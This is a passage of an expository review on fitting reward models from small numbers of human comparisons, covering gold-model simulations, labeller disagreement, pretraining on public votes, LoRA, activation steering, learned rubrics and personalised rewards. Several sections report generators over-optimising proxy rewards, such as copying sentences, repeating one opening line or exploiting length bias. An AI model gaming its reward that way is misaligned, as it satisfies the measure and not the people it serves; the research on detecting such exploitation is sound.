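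They made 100,000 comparisons in this way and kept 10 per cent for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, or on subsets of it when studying dataset size. They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

Labels in this design require only computing time, so Gao and colleagues could run best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples per prompt and check the gold score at every stage of training. These checks show when over-optimisation begins. With human labellers, each check would require new judgements.

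To compare reward models, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the untuned generator's answers averaged zero. Because the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, its labels didn't indicate the size of the gap between scores. They restored the proxies' scale afterwards by adjusting them on labels that included the gold model's degree of confidence.

Other researchers have since repeated the design with public models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter generator. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) applied the design to small data, starting from 1,000 comparisons. Its reward model picked the best of several answers, and a separate gold model scored the chosen answers.

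Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design leaves out the difference between the labels and what people really want. The copied summaries show how much this difference can matter. A gold model fitted to those labellers' choices would probably have scored copying highly, and the copying generator would have counted as a success. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be too similar to each other. If the gold and proxy models make the same mistake, the gold score won't fall when the generator exploits it.

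An experiment on story writing ran into this difficulty. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. Its ratings matched the votes on 79 per cent of unseen pairs of human-written stories, but nobody had checked them against human judgements of the optimised generators' stories. In one setting, 94 per cent of a generator's stories opened with the same line when its gold rating peaked. The team also used a different language model to compare the outputs of two rival training methods. It chose the output of the method that the gold model rated higher in 42 of 80 comparisons. The 95 per cent interval was 42 to 63 per cent, so the result neither supports nor refutes the gold model's ranking.

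### Can a chatbot play the labeller?

A cheaper substitute is a general language model that plays a person from a written profile. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier and asked them to talk to four chatbots, including two they had tuned on those ratings. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant.

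The simulated participants reproduced the overall standing of the four chatbots very well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but predicted individual preferences poorly. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite chatbot 40 per cent of the time when it read that person's own conversations and 32 per cent when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings put the same chatbot first 69 per cent of the time. Errors on individuals matter for reward learning because a reward model learns from single judgements, and in a small dataset errors average out less than they do in an overall ranking based on thousands of judgements.

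*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that a gain seen with simulated users can disappear with real people. It tested two methods that infer a user's taste from their edits to summaries. With GPT-4o as the user, both beat the baseline after a single round. Among 30 real participants, only one of the two methods brought a significant improvement, and the people in that group had mostly just cut sentences, apparently from fatigue. The groups had only 8 to 13 members and gave edits instead of comparisons, so the study provides little evidence of how large the problem is for reward models.

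### How often do labellers agree?

Disagreement between people determines how noisy a realistic simulation should be and how accurate a reward model can get. Ziegler and colleagues measured this disagreement on 100 queries for each of two tasks, which two of them answered alongside the hired labellers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives a more recent figure, based on 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts.

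| Who judged | Choice | Agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two authors | Best of four texts | 62% (sentiment), 61% (summaries) | 25% |
| An author and a hired labeller | Best of four texts | 44%, 38% | 25% |
| Two hired labellers | Best of four texts | 38%, 46% | 25% |
| Two experts | Better of two reports | 71% | 50% |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38 and 46 per cent as the agreement between authors and labellers, but the appendix gives these as the rates between two labellers. Either way, the hired labellers agreed far less than the authors did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the authors reached about 0.49, the research-report experts 0.43, and the labellers 0.17 on sentiment and 0.28 on summaries.

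People also disagree with themselves, especially when their preference is slight. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one answer slightly better chose the same answer three days later in 17 of 29 cases, little better than chance. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't record a preference, because people asked about something they have never considered will make up an answer on the spot. In their analysis, removing the least consistent labellers from existing data changed the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

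More labels average out random errors, but they can't remove a difference between groups of labellers. Extra labels from crowdworkers would bring a reward model closer to the crowdworkers' preferences, not to those of experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6 per cent of the time, counting ties, and chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time.

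### Accuracy, win rate and gold score

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons on which the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score. It is the easiest measure to run because it doesn't require optimising a generator, but it is imprecise when the held-out set is small. If a reward model gets 70 of 100 held-out pairs right, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 61 to 79 per cent, which is wide enough to hide the benefit of doubling the training set.

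Disagreement between labellers limits the accuracy that any model can reach. The research-report study treats the experts' 71.4 per cent agreement as a practical ceiling, and its own model reached 65.7 per cent. The true ceiling may be higher. A model that always predicted the more popular answer would match a single expert's choice 83 per cent of the time if the disagreement is spread evenly across pairs, or 71 per cent if it is concentrated on a few hard ones. If the test labels are majority votes, the limit could be higher still.

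A more serious weakness is that held-out pairs usually have the same gaps in coverage as the training pairs. Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of judge model, both of which write a verdict on a pair instead of computing a score. Judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold model's held-out labels more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight settings, generators trained with judges that answered immediately reached higher peak gold ratings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model answered without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the lower ratings. Comparing two versions of the same reasoning judge avoids both problems. Training with the earlier version, which was 79.2 per cent accurate, produced a better generator than training with the later one, which was 82.3 per cent accurate.

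Win rates measure what a developer cares about, but they depend on the opponent and the judges. The summarisation generator won 96 per cent of contests on Reddit posts against the untuned generator and 45 per cent against three copied sentences. In Jha's data, replacing experts with crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between two dataset sizes may be due to the choice of judges.

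Many studies save money by having a language model judge head-to-head tests. The three models that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points, and reversed their verdict on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. Showing each pair in both orders exposes these reversals. A small human check can catch gross errors. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) had four people make 250 comparisons for each head-to-head test, and their verdicts broadly matched the automatic ones. With 250 comparisons, sampling error is about 6 points either way, so such a check can confirm a large advantage but not a small one.

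The gold score after optimisation does not depend on an opponent or have the sampling error of a human panel, and researchers can track it throughout a generator's training. It is the best of these measures for locating over-optimisation, but its reliability is limited by that of the gold model.

### What a sound comparison of dataset sizes controls

Each smaller dataset should be a subset of the larger ones. If the 1,000-label set includes the 500-label set, any change in quality comes from the added labels rather than from drawing a better sample. The first 500 labels can still be unusually good or bad, so the experimenter should repeat the whole series with several random draws.

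Each dataset size also needs several seeds. Two reward models fitted to the same labels differ because the new head starts from random weights and the data arrive in a different order, and reinforcement learning adds more randomness. Ziegler and colleagues used five seeds with the mock labeller but found it too expensive to repeat the experiments with human labellers. Their odd results, such as the 60,000-label generator losing to the 30,000-label one, came from the experiments with human labellers.

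A larger dataset usually also means more training steps. In the sentiment and description tests, one pass in batches of eight took 625 updates for 5,000 labels and 2,500 for 20,000, so any gain from the larger set could come from the extra updates alone. Gao and colleagues ruled this out for their own setup, where four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, but one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

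Comparisons between dataset sizes also need to match the strength of optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same KL penalty but different seeds could end at quite different distances from the original generator, so they adjusted the penalty during training to reach a set KL divergence, 10 for sentiment and 6 for description. Without such a control, a larger dataset may appear to help only because the generator trained with it moved further from the original.

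Experiments with simulated labels should include noisy labels as well as noiseless ones. If the labels always match a gold model's scores, one label is enough to show which of two outputs scores higher. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a majority vote needs nine labels to be 95 per cent reliable. Noiseless experiments can therefore make small datasets look far more useful than they would be with human labels.

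*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests both versions. In the noisy one, it flips 25 per cent of the labels at random because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. This may be too much noise, since two labellers who each err independently on 25 per cent of pairs would disagree on 37.5 per cent. Under the same assumption, a disagreement rate of 25 per cent corresponds to an error rate of about 15 per cent.

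Random flipping also mislabels obvious pairs as often as difficult ones. The Gemini-based simulator in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) instead draws each choice with its Bradley–Terry probability, so most errors fall on close pairs. This seems more realistic, given the participants who wavered over slight preferences. Neither method simulates biases that labellers share, such as a preference for copied sentences.

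Only judges who didn't supply the training labels can reveal a shared bias of that kind. They should come from a different pool, and their instructions should name the faults the first group might have missed. The exception is a reward model of one person's taste, which only that person can judge. Branwen was therefore the right judge of his own tunes, and he rated them without knowing which generator had made each one. Kirk and colleagues went further by testing their participants two years after the original ratings and in new conversations, so that nobody could repeat an earlier choice.

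## Does pretraining reduce the number of comparisons needed?

Pretraining on a vast amount of text helps explain why a few thousand comparisons can be enough to fit a reward model. A network that predicts the next word well has to represent whether a passage is polite, on topic or consistent with what came before, and people judge answers by many of the same properties. The network then only has to learn from the comparisons how much people value each property.

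If polite and rude answers differ along some direction in the pretrained network's features, training only has to set how strongly the linear head's weights point in that direction. A hundred evenly matched comparisons are enough for a rough estimate. An untrained network would also have to learn which words are rude from the same hundred comparisons.

Some of these directions seem to apply across very different subjects. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs of answers from the mathematics board of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. The model's choices between general chatbot answers matched people's 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for a model trained on pairs from all of Stack Exchange.

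### How much of the network to train

Training only the head leaves the fewest weights to estimate, 4,096 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that the language model has learned general features from a huge body of text, while the head has learned only from preference data. Developers can then retrain the head on a small dataset. But the frozen network can't learn new features, so if its existing ones don't separate a subtle factual error from a correct statement, more labels won't help.

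Full fine-tuning adjusts all 8 billion weights. It can build the missing feature, but it can also memorise a few thousand comparisons.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between the two. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The correction can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which uses LoRA in a reward model, having fewer trainable weights makes training more stable.

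LoRA still trains far more weights than a small dataset has comparisons. Rank 32 in all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B gives about 84 million trainable weights. A thousand comparisons can't determine that many weights, so if LoRA resists overfitting on a dataset of that size, it is probably because it keeps the network close to its pretrained state.

Direct evidence on the choice is limited. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) analyses a network simple enough to solve mathematically. In that network, a rank-one correction consistently beat the frozen network, but fine-tuning gave worse results when pretraining had produced uninformative features. In *Tiny Reward Models* (2025), a variant of LoRA beat full fine-tuning on reasoning preferences in networks of 150 and 400 million parameters, but the study varied several settings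 together and did not test each one separately.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether staying close to the pretrained features helps. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with LoRA and penalised the distance between the network's internal states and those of a frozen copy. The labels came from a smaller reward model, the teacher, and they measured how far the larger model outperformed it on datasets that neither had trained on. In one test, the penalty raised the lead from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. The method came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons of gains on familiar and unfamiliar data. The gains didn't always transfer, and one model trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Labels from people contain different errors from those of a small model, so the size of the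 benefit may not carry over to human labels.

### Public votes before human labels

Ordinary pretraining teaches a network to predict text, including bad text. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on human labels. They collected 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers with different vote scores, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism, counting the restored text as better. These judgements were free because people had already made them for other reasons.

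The team then fine-tuned networks of up to 52 billion parameters on small datasets and measured accuracy on unseen examples. With 500 pairs, the extra stage substantially improved the accuracy of networks above about 1 billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large networks still benefited, though less. These results are averages over seven tasks. Only one, choosing between summaries, used human comparisons of a model's outputs. The others involved choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene or making moral judgements, so the average is only indirect evidence about learning from preference labels.

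The form of the pretraining data also mattered. For each pair in which answer A ranked above answer B, Askell and colleagues labeled the answers and trained the network to rank "good: A" above "bad: A" and "bad: B" above "good: B". Compared with pretraining on the rankings themselves, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suggested that a detailed ranking learned from one website may have to be unlearned for a new task, while a rough sense of good and bad is easier to adapt.

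An extra pretraining stage that used only the preference loss helped when there were very few labels, but with more labels it did worse than skipping the stage. The team suspected that the network had learned superficial cues such as length. The stage helped consistently when they also trained the network to predict the text of the better answer. Text prediction alone gave about the same results as skipping the stage, so the gain did not come simply from training on more text.

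Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the three-stage procedure. Their reward models learned first from ordinary text, then from the same three public sources and finally from human comparisons, with one pass over the data at each stage. The main human dataset had about 140,000 comparisons, so it was no longer small. For the helpfulness comparisons, they fitted the formula

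accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the labels adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the parameters about half a point. Such slow growth is what one would expect if the first labels do most of the work of choosing a direction. But all the reward models had gone through the extra stage, so the formula can't show how much that stage contributed.

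### WorldPM and 15 million pairs

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, applied the idea to newer models and more data. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers to predict which answer had more net votes. They chose Stack Exchange because its data gave better results than Reddit's or Quora's on five benchmarks. They also used those benchmarks in the final evaluation, which may slightly inflate the results.

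The effect of more pretraining data depended on the test. All three models became better at rejecting well-written answers that contained planted errors or ignored the question. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the smallest improved on none of these tests. On subjective tests, where the labels record the preferences of people or GPT-4, no model kept improving.

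The team then fine-tuned the two larger models on three preference datasets, starting from WorldPM or the ordinary language model. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons, made by trained annotators; UltraFeedback has about 100,000 and RLHFlow about 800,000. The paper describes all three as human datasets, although GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from starting with WorldPM.

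| Kind of test | 7B model, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B model, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective preference | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Checkable answers | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Planted faults | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Safety | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

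In every row, the gains are largest with 7,000 comparisons. The paper reports relative changes, which look bigger than changes in percentage points. Its largest gain, 14 per cent on a programming test, is a rise in accuracy from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent, or 8.5 points.

These results also give a rough estimate of how many labels WorldPM saves. On checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9 per cent with WorldPM and 7,000 comparisons. Without WorldPM, it averaged 72.2 per cent with 100,000 comparisons and 78.1 per cent with 800,000. On human choices from Chatbot Arena, the scores were 66.7, 65.1 and 68.1 per cent, in the same order. WorldPM with a small dataset therefore beat a dataset 14 times as large, but not one over 100 times as large. The datasets differ in quality and in who labelled them, so some of this advantage may come from HelpSteer2's careful annotators. The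 saving also applies only to new labels, since the method uses 15 million existing ones.

The advantage carried over to selecting outputs. This was tested on Arena Hard, which uses a language model to judge responses to difficult prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter generator and best-of-64 sampling, WorldPM raised the score from 65.9 to 70.3 after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, and from 72.4 to 74.6 after fine-tuning on RLHFlow.

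### Why the subjective tests stopped improving

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the stall to style. Early in pretraining, the reward model relied heavily on answer length. It was right on 82 per cent of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 per cent of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly while accuracy on the first stayed about the same, so the model came to rely less on length. In the subjective tests, the GPT-4 judge and many of the human judges favoured long or heavily formatted answers, so a model that ignored style agreed with them less.

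The team checked this explanation by adding length, lists, headings and bold text to the formula that predicted each choice. With style accounted for, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but more pretraining data still didn't help. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where the stall also occurred. Wang and colleagues suspect that Stack Exchange voters' preferences conflict with the test labels in other ways, but they leave the question open.

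A best-of-256 experiment supports the idea of conflicting standards. The reward model chose among answers from a 7-billion-parameter generator, and two automatic judges scored its choices. On Arena Hard, where the instructions call for concise answers, the choices kept improving up to about 10 million pretraining pairs. On AlpacaEval, which calls only for the output people would prefer and tends to reward length, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after just 600,000 pairs.

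### When old preferences conflict with new ones

Askell and colleagues used an artificial task to control how far the old preferences differed from the new ones. They put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and trained networks to predict which of two symbols came first. They first trained some networks on a version of this order scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. The more scrambled that version was, the more comparisons the network then needed to learn the original order. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pretrained networks did worse than networks with no pretraining. Real preferences are less arbitrary than a random order, but the experiment shows that pretraining on other people's preferences can increase the number of comparisons needed when those preferences differ enough from the new ones.

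Ordinary language pretraining also leaves preferences that the labels may not correct. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten public reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

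The public models differed in more than their starting networks, so the team trained its own Gemma and Llama reward models on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. In runs on another dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the difference shrank as comparisons were added, and Christian and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 were needed to offset it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on the other two even after 100,000. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the networks had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. But these datasets were far larger than the few thousand comparisons usually meant by "small", so when a reward model is fitted to a small dataset, many of its preferences probably come from the network it started as.

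Other preferences are much easier to change. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found that 1,000 comparisons from one narrow subject could overturn preferences that two reward models had learned from 26 million. This difference likely arises because all 1,000 labels pushed in the same direction, while general preference datasets seldom ask people to choose between freedom and love. Labels can quickly change a preference they address consistently and leave others almost unchanged. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset won't show which preferences barely changed.

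Biases can also reach the final output through the generator. Bai and colleagues found no substantial gender bias in their reward models' scores for sentences linking occupations with gendered words, but the gender biases of their trained generators closely followed those of the initial language models.

Keeping a reward model close to its pretrained features may therefore preserve the biases in those features, although the penalty Le and colleagues used to do this often improved results on unfamiliar datasets. Christian and colleagues examined two public reward models trained with a different method that also protects the original network's language abilities. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons. The researchers didn't test whether this protection caused the gap, which would require training the same networks on the same labels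 with and without it.

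## Can a reward function be fitted to fewer than a hundred comparisons?

Fewer than a hundred comparisons can be enough to make the few remaining choices in a system that already judges fairly well. Three methods from 2025 do this without changing the large model's weights. Activation Reward Models use the comparisons to alter some of a model's internal activations, Auto-Rubric turns them into written criteria, and PReF uses them to set a few weights for one person. The label counts look small partly because they don't include the information that comes from the large model or from other people's labels.

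### Steering a judge from the inside

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) starts from a model that can already answer questions about text and images. The researchers put each labelled example into a fixed template, which shows a prompt and an answer and asks whether the answer meets a stated criterion. Another version shows two answers and asks which is better. As the model processes the template, each of its attention heads (components that pass information between words) outputs a list of numbers. The researchers record this output z at the last token, just before the model gives its verdict, and average it over the n examples. For head h, the average is

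μ(h) = (1/n) · [z₁(h) + z₂(h) + … + zₙ(h)].

Most heads matter little for the judgement, so the researchers search for the useful ones by trial and error. They draw a set of heads at random, replace their outputs with the averages and test the model on labelled examples. Over 600 steps, heads that help produce correct verdicts become more likely to be drawn. To score a new answer, the researchers replace the chosen heads' outputs with the averages, ask the model whether the answer meets the criterion and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward.

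They tested the method on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, with up to 130 labelled examples for each of four categories. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the better answer in 72.0 per cent of pairs. Eight labelled examples in the prompt raised this to 74.6 per cent, and the inserted activations raised it to 77.2 per cent. A weaker model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored 57.9 per cent without examples, 50.7 per cent with eight examples in the prompt and 68.8 per cent with the activations. Fine-tuning Qwen with LoRA on 130 examples gave 73.6 per cent.

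The number of examples made little difference. Qwen scored 76.1 per cent with 12 examples, 76.7 with 20, 76.0 with 40 and 76.9 with 80. This suggests that the labels mainly specify which judgement to make, and that the model was already able to make it.

On a second benchmark, which mixes text with images, the benefit was narrow. LLaVA's overall accuracy rose from 48.0 to 53.8 per cent, but only because its accuracy on safety rose from 4.9 to 81.6 per cent. Accuracy fell in all six other categories. A score of 4.9 per cent on a choice between two answers means the model almost always picked the wrong one, so the safety gain only required reversing a consistent error.

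The researchers also built PreferenceHack, a test of known biases, by having GPT-4o-mini make incorrect answers longer, more neatly formatted or more cheerful. They used 80 labelled examples for each bias, and Qwen's accuracy on the length test rose from 1.4 to 78.4 per cent. But the longer answer in that test is always wrong, so a judge could do well by picking the shorter one. Eighty labels can therefore cancel a bias towards length, but it is unclear whether the model's choices depended any more on the facts.

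In all these tests, the labelled examples came from the same categories as the test questions. According to the paper, the method is likely to help less on broad subjects such as mathematics, where a few examples can't represent geometry, number theory and other topics. Accuracy also depends on how researchers use the examples. LLaVA's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 68.8 to 64.9 per cent when they used four examples instead of two for each entry in the average. The method also needs access to a model's internal signals, so it can't be used with models that companies offer only through an online service.

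### Turning comparisons into written criteria

Labels can also be used to produce instructions that people can read and edit. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, Auto-Rubric, in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads one comparison at a time and writes criteria to explain the choice. It then judges the same pair using those criteria. If it picks the answer that the labeller rejected, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On pairs with human labels, the model's judgements matched 86 per cent of the labels at the start and 96 per cent after revision.

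The resulting pool contains many near-duplicates. To thin it out, the researchers convert each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and look for a set of vectors that point in different directions. For a set of m criteria, with the vectors as the columns of a matrix E, they maximise

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)),

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. A single criterion with a vector of length 1 gives C = 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding a criterion with a perpendicular vector raises it to 1.10. Adding a duplicate of one of those two then lowers it to 1.07. The program adds whichever criterion raises C most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

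Xie and colleagues processed the comparisons in batches of ten and stopped when two batches in a row had added almost nothing to the set of criteria. They reached that point after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. They then grouped these under five headings, including factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements and clear structure.

A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was then given the criteria and tested on four benchmarks. Most questions on the main benchmark, RewardBench 2, require picking the best of four answers.

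| Judge or reward model | Comparisons used | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 0 | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, labelled pairs in the prompt | 5 | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, hand-written Arena-Hard instructions | 0 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned criteria | 70 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% | 82.0% |
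| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | About 40 million | 86.5% | 90.9% |

With 70 comparisons, the judge scored higher than a reward model trained on 26 million. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data, but the untrained judge had already matched that reward model on average without any comparisons. The 70 comparisons raised the judge's average by 2.8 points, which still left it 6.3 points below the best trained reward model.

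Much of the gain on RewardBench 2 also came from having any sensible instructions. Hand-written instructions, which required no labels, produced about 70 per cent of that gain. With the larger Qwen3-32B, they scored 83.2 per cent, against 82.3 per cent for the learned criteria. Even a random selection from the pool of criteria raised that model's score from 75.6 to 79.1 per cent.

The judge has to be good already. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8 per cent on RewardBench 2 with a plain prompt and only 45.4 per cent with the learned criteria. The comparison with trained reward models also leaves out the compute needed for each verdict. The judge reasons in writing before each verdict, and on RewardBench 2 the researchers took a majority vote over ten attempts, while a reward model scores an answer in one pass. Strictly speaking, the method doesn't produce a reward model, because the judge compares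 answers instead of scoring each one separately.

A judge with learned criteria can be used to train a generator. Xie and colleagues had such a judge label pairs of answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3 to 54.2 per cent, and from 42.8 to 57.0 per cent after a correction for style. Labels from a Skywork reward model led to a higher raw win rate (55.1 per cent) but a lower corrected one (50.3 per cent). The figures for the starting model and for Skywork come from another study, so small differences may reflect differences in set-up.

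### When the criteria are wrong

A criterion can recover a label without giving the right reason for it. If the preferred answer happens to be shorter, a criterion that favors brevity passes the check as easily as one that favors accuracy. The compression step doesn't catch this mistake, because it selects criteria only for how much they differ from each other. For the same reason, the fact that the process stopped at 70 pairs is weak evidence that people judge by only a few criteria. Qwen3-32B may just have stopped producing new ones.

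*RubricBench* (2026) compares criteria written by models with criteria written by people. The best automatic method, which started from general criteria supplied by people, recovered 53.8 per cent of the human criteria. In one example, the task can't be completed as stated. The human criteria require the answer to make this clear, while the model's criteria are a checklist of features, such as the use of particular software libraries. Using the checklist, the judge accepted a misleading answer that looked complete and rejected an honest one with working code.

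Criteria written by models are often flawed. *C2* (2026) examined 80 sets written by an untrained Qwen3-8B, with the model's identity hidden from the reviewers, and found that 26 per cent contained irrelevant criteria and 34 per cent were ambiguous. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that replacing model-written criteria with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27 per cent on 1,147 hard comparisons. It attributes the gap to model-written criteria that focus on format and length and neglect unstated requirements such as safety.

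The models in these studies wrote their criteria without seeing which answer people preferred, so criteria learned from labels may be better. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns its criteria from preference pairs and compares them with human criteria. On RubricBench, only the learned criteria gave the right verdict on 152 pairs, and only the human criteria did on 155. Human criteria were 10 pairs ahead on code and 6 ahead on safety, while the learned ones were 7 ahead on open-ended preferences. A small set of comparisons therefore seems a better source of criteria for matters of taste than for requirements that an expert could write down.

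Changing the dataset could affect the result much more than drawing different pairs from the same dataset. Xie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with different samples from one human-labelled dataset, and the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. On RM-Bench, another of the four benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 87.7 per cent with a plain prompt, 83.2 with criteria from the human-labelled dataset and 88.7 with criteria from one that GPT-4 had labelled. The criteria that lowered Qwen3-14B's score helped most other judges on that benchmark, so a team should test a list of criteria on the judge that will use it.

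### A few weights for each person

General criteria and general reward models leave out much of what individuals want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model picked correctly in 66 to 75 per cent of pairs, depending on the subject, and the 20-billion-parameter version did worse.

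Learning one person's taste from scratch takes too many labels. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that a reward model trained on one user's choices needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Their alternative, PReF, assumes that people value the same qualities to different degrees. The reward that user i assigns to answer y for prompt x is

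rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢJφJ(x, y).

The base reward functions φ₁ to φJ are the same for everyone, and only the weights λ differ from user to user. If one function measures formality and another length, someone who likes short, formal answers has a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second. Each person's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers learn the base functions from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few patterns that best reproduce a table, and train a network to predict those patterns from the text. Then they adjust the network and all the users' weights together to make the recorded choices more probable. Doubling every base function and halving every weight would leave the rewards unchanged, so they penalize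 large weights to keep the scales of the functions and weights from drifting.

For a new user, the network stays fixed and ordinary logistic regression estimates only the J weights. With six base functions, the 4d/n rule for the average squared error implies that this takes about 680 times fewer comparisons than fitting a linear head with 4,096 features to the same precision.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings. With fewer than ten labels per new user, PReF scored 10 to 15 per cent higher than a single reward model for everyone, measured by the area under the ROC curve (guessing scores 0.5). A language model acting as judge preferred PReF's personalised answers to ordinary ones 76.7 per cent of the time after five labels and 80.2 per cent after ten. It preferred answers generated with the participants' own written instructions 61.9 per cent of the time.

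The team also fixed the budget at 40 labels per user and varied the number of base functions. Accuracy improved up to about six functions and hardly at all after that. More functions can describe more kinds of taste, but they leave more weights to estimate from the same 40 labels.

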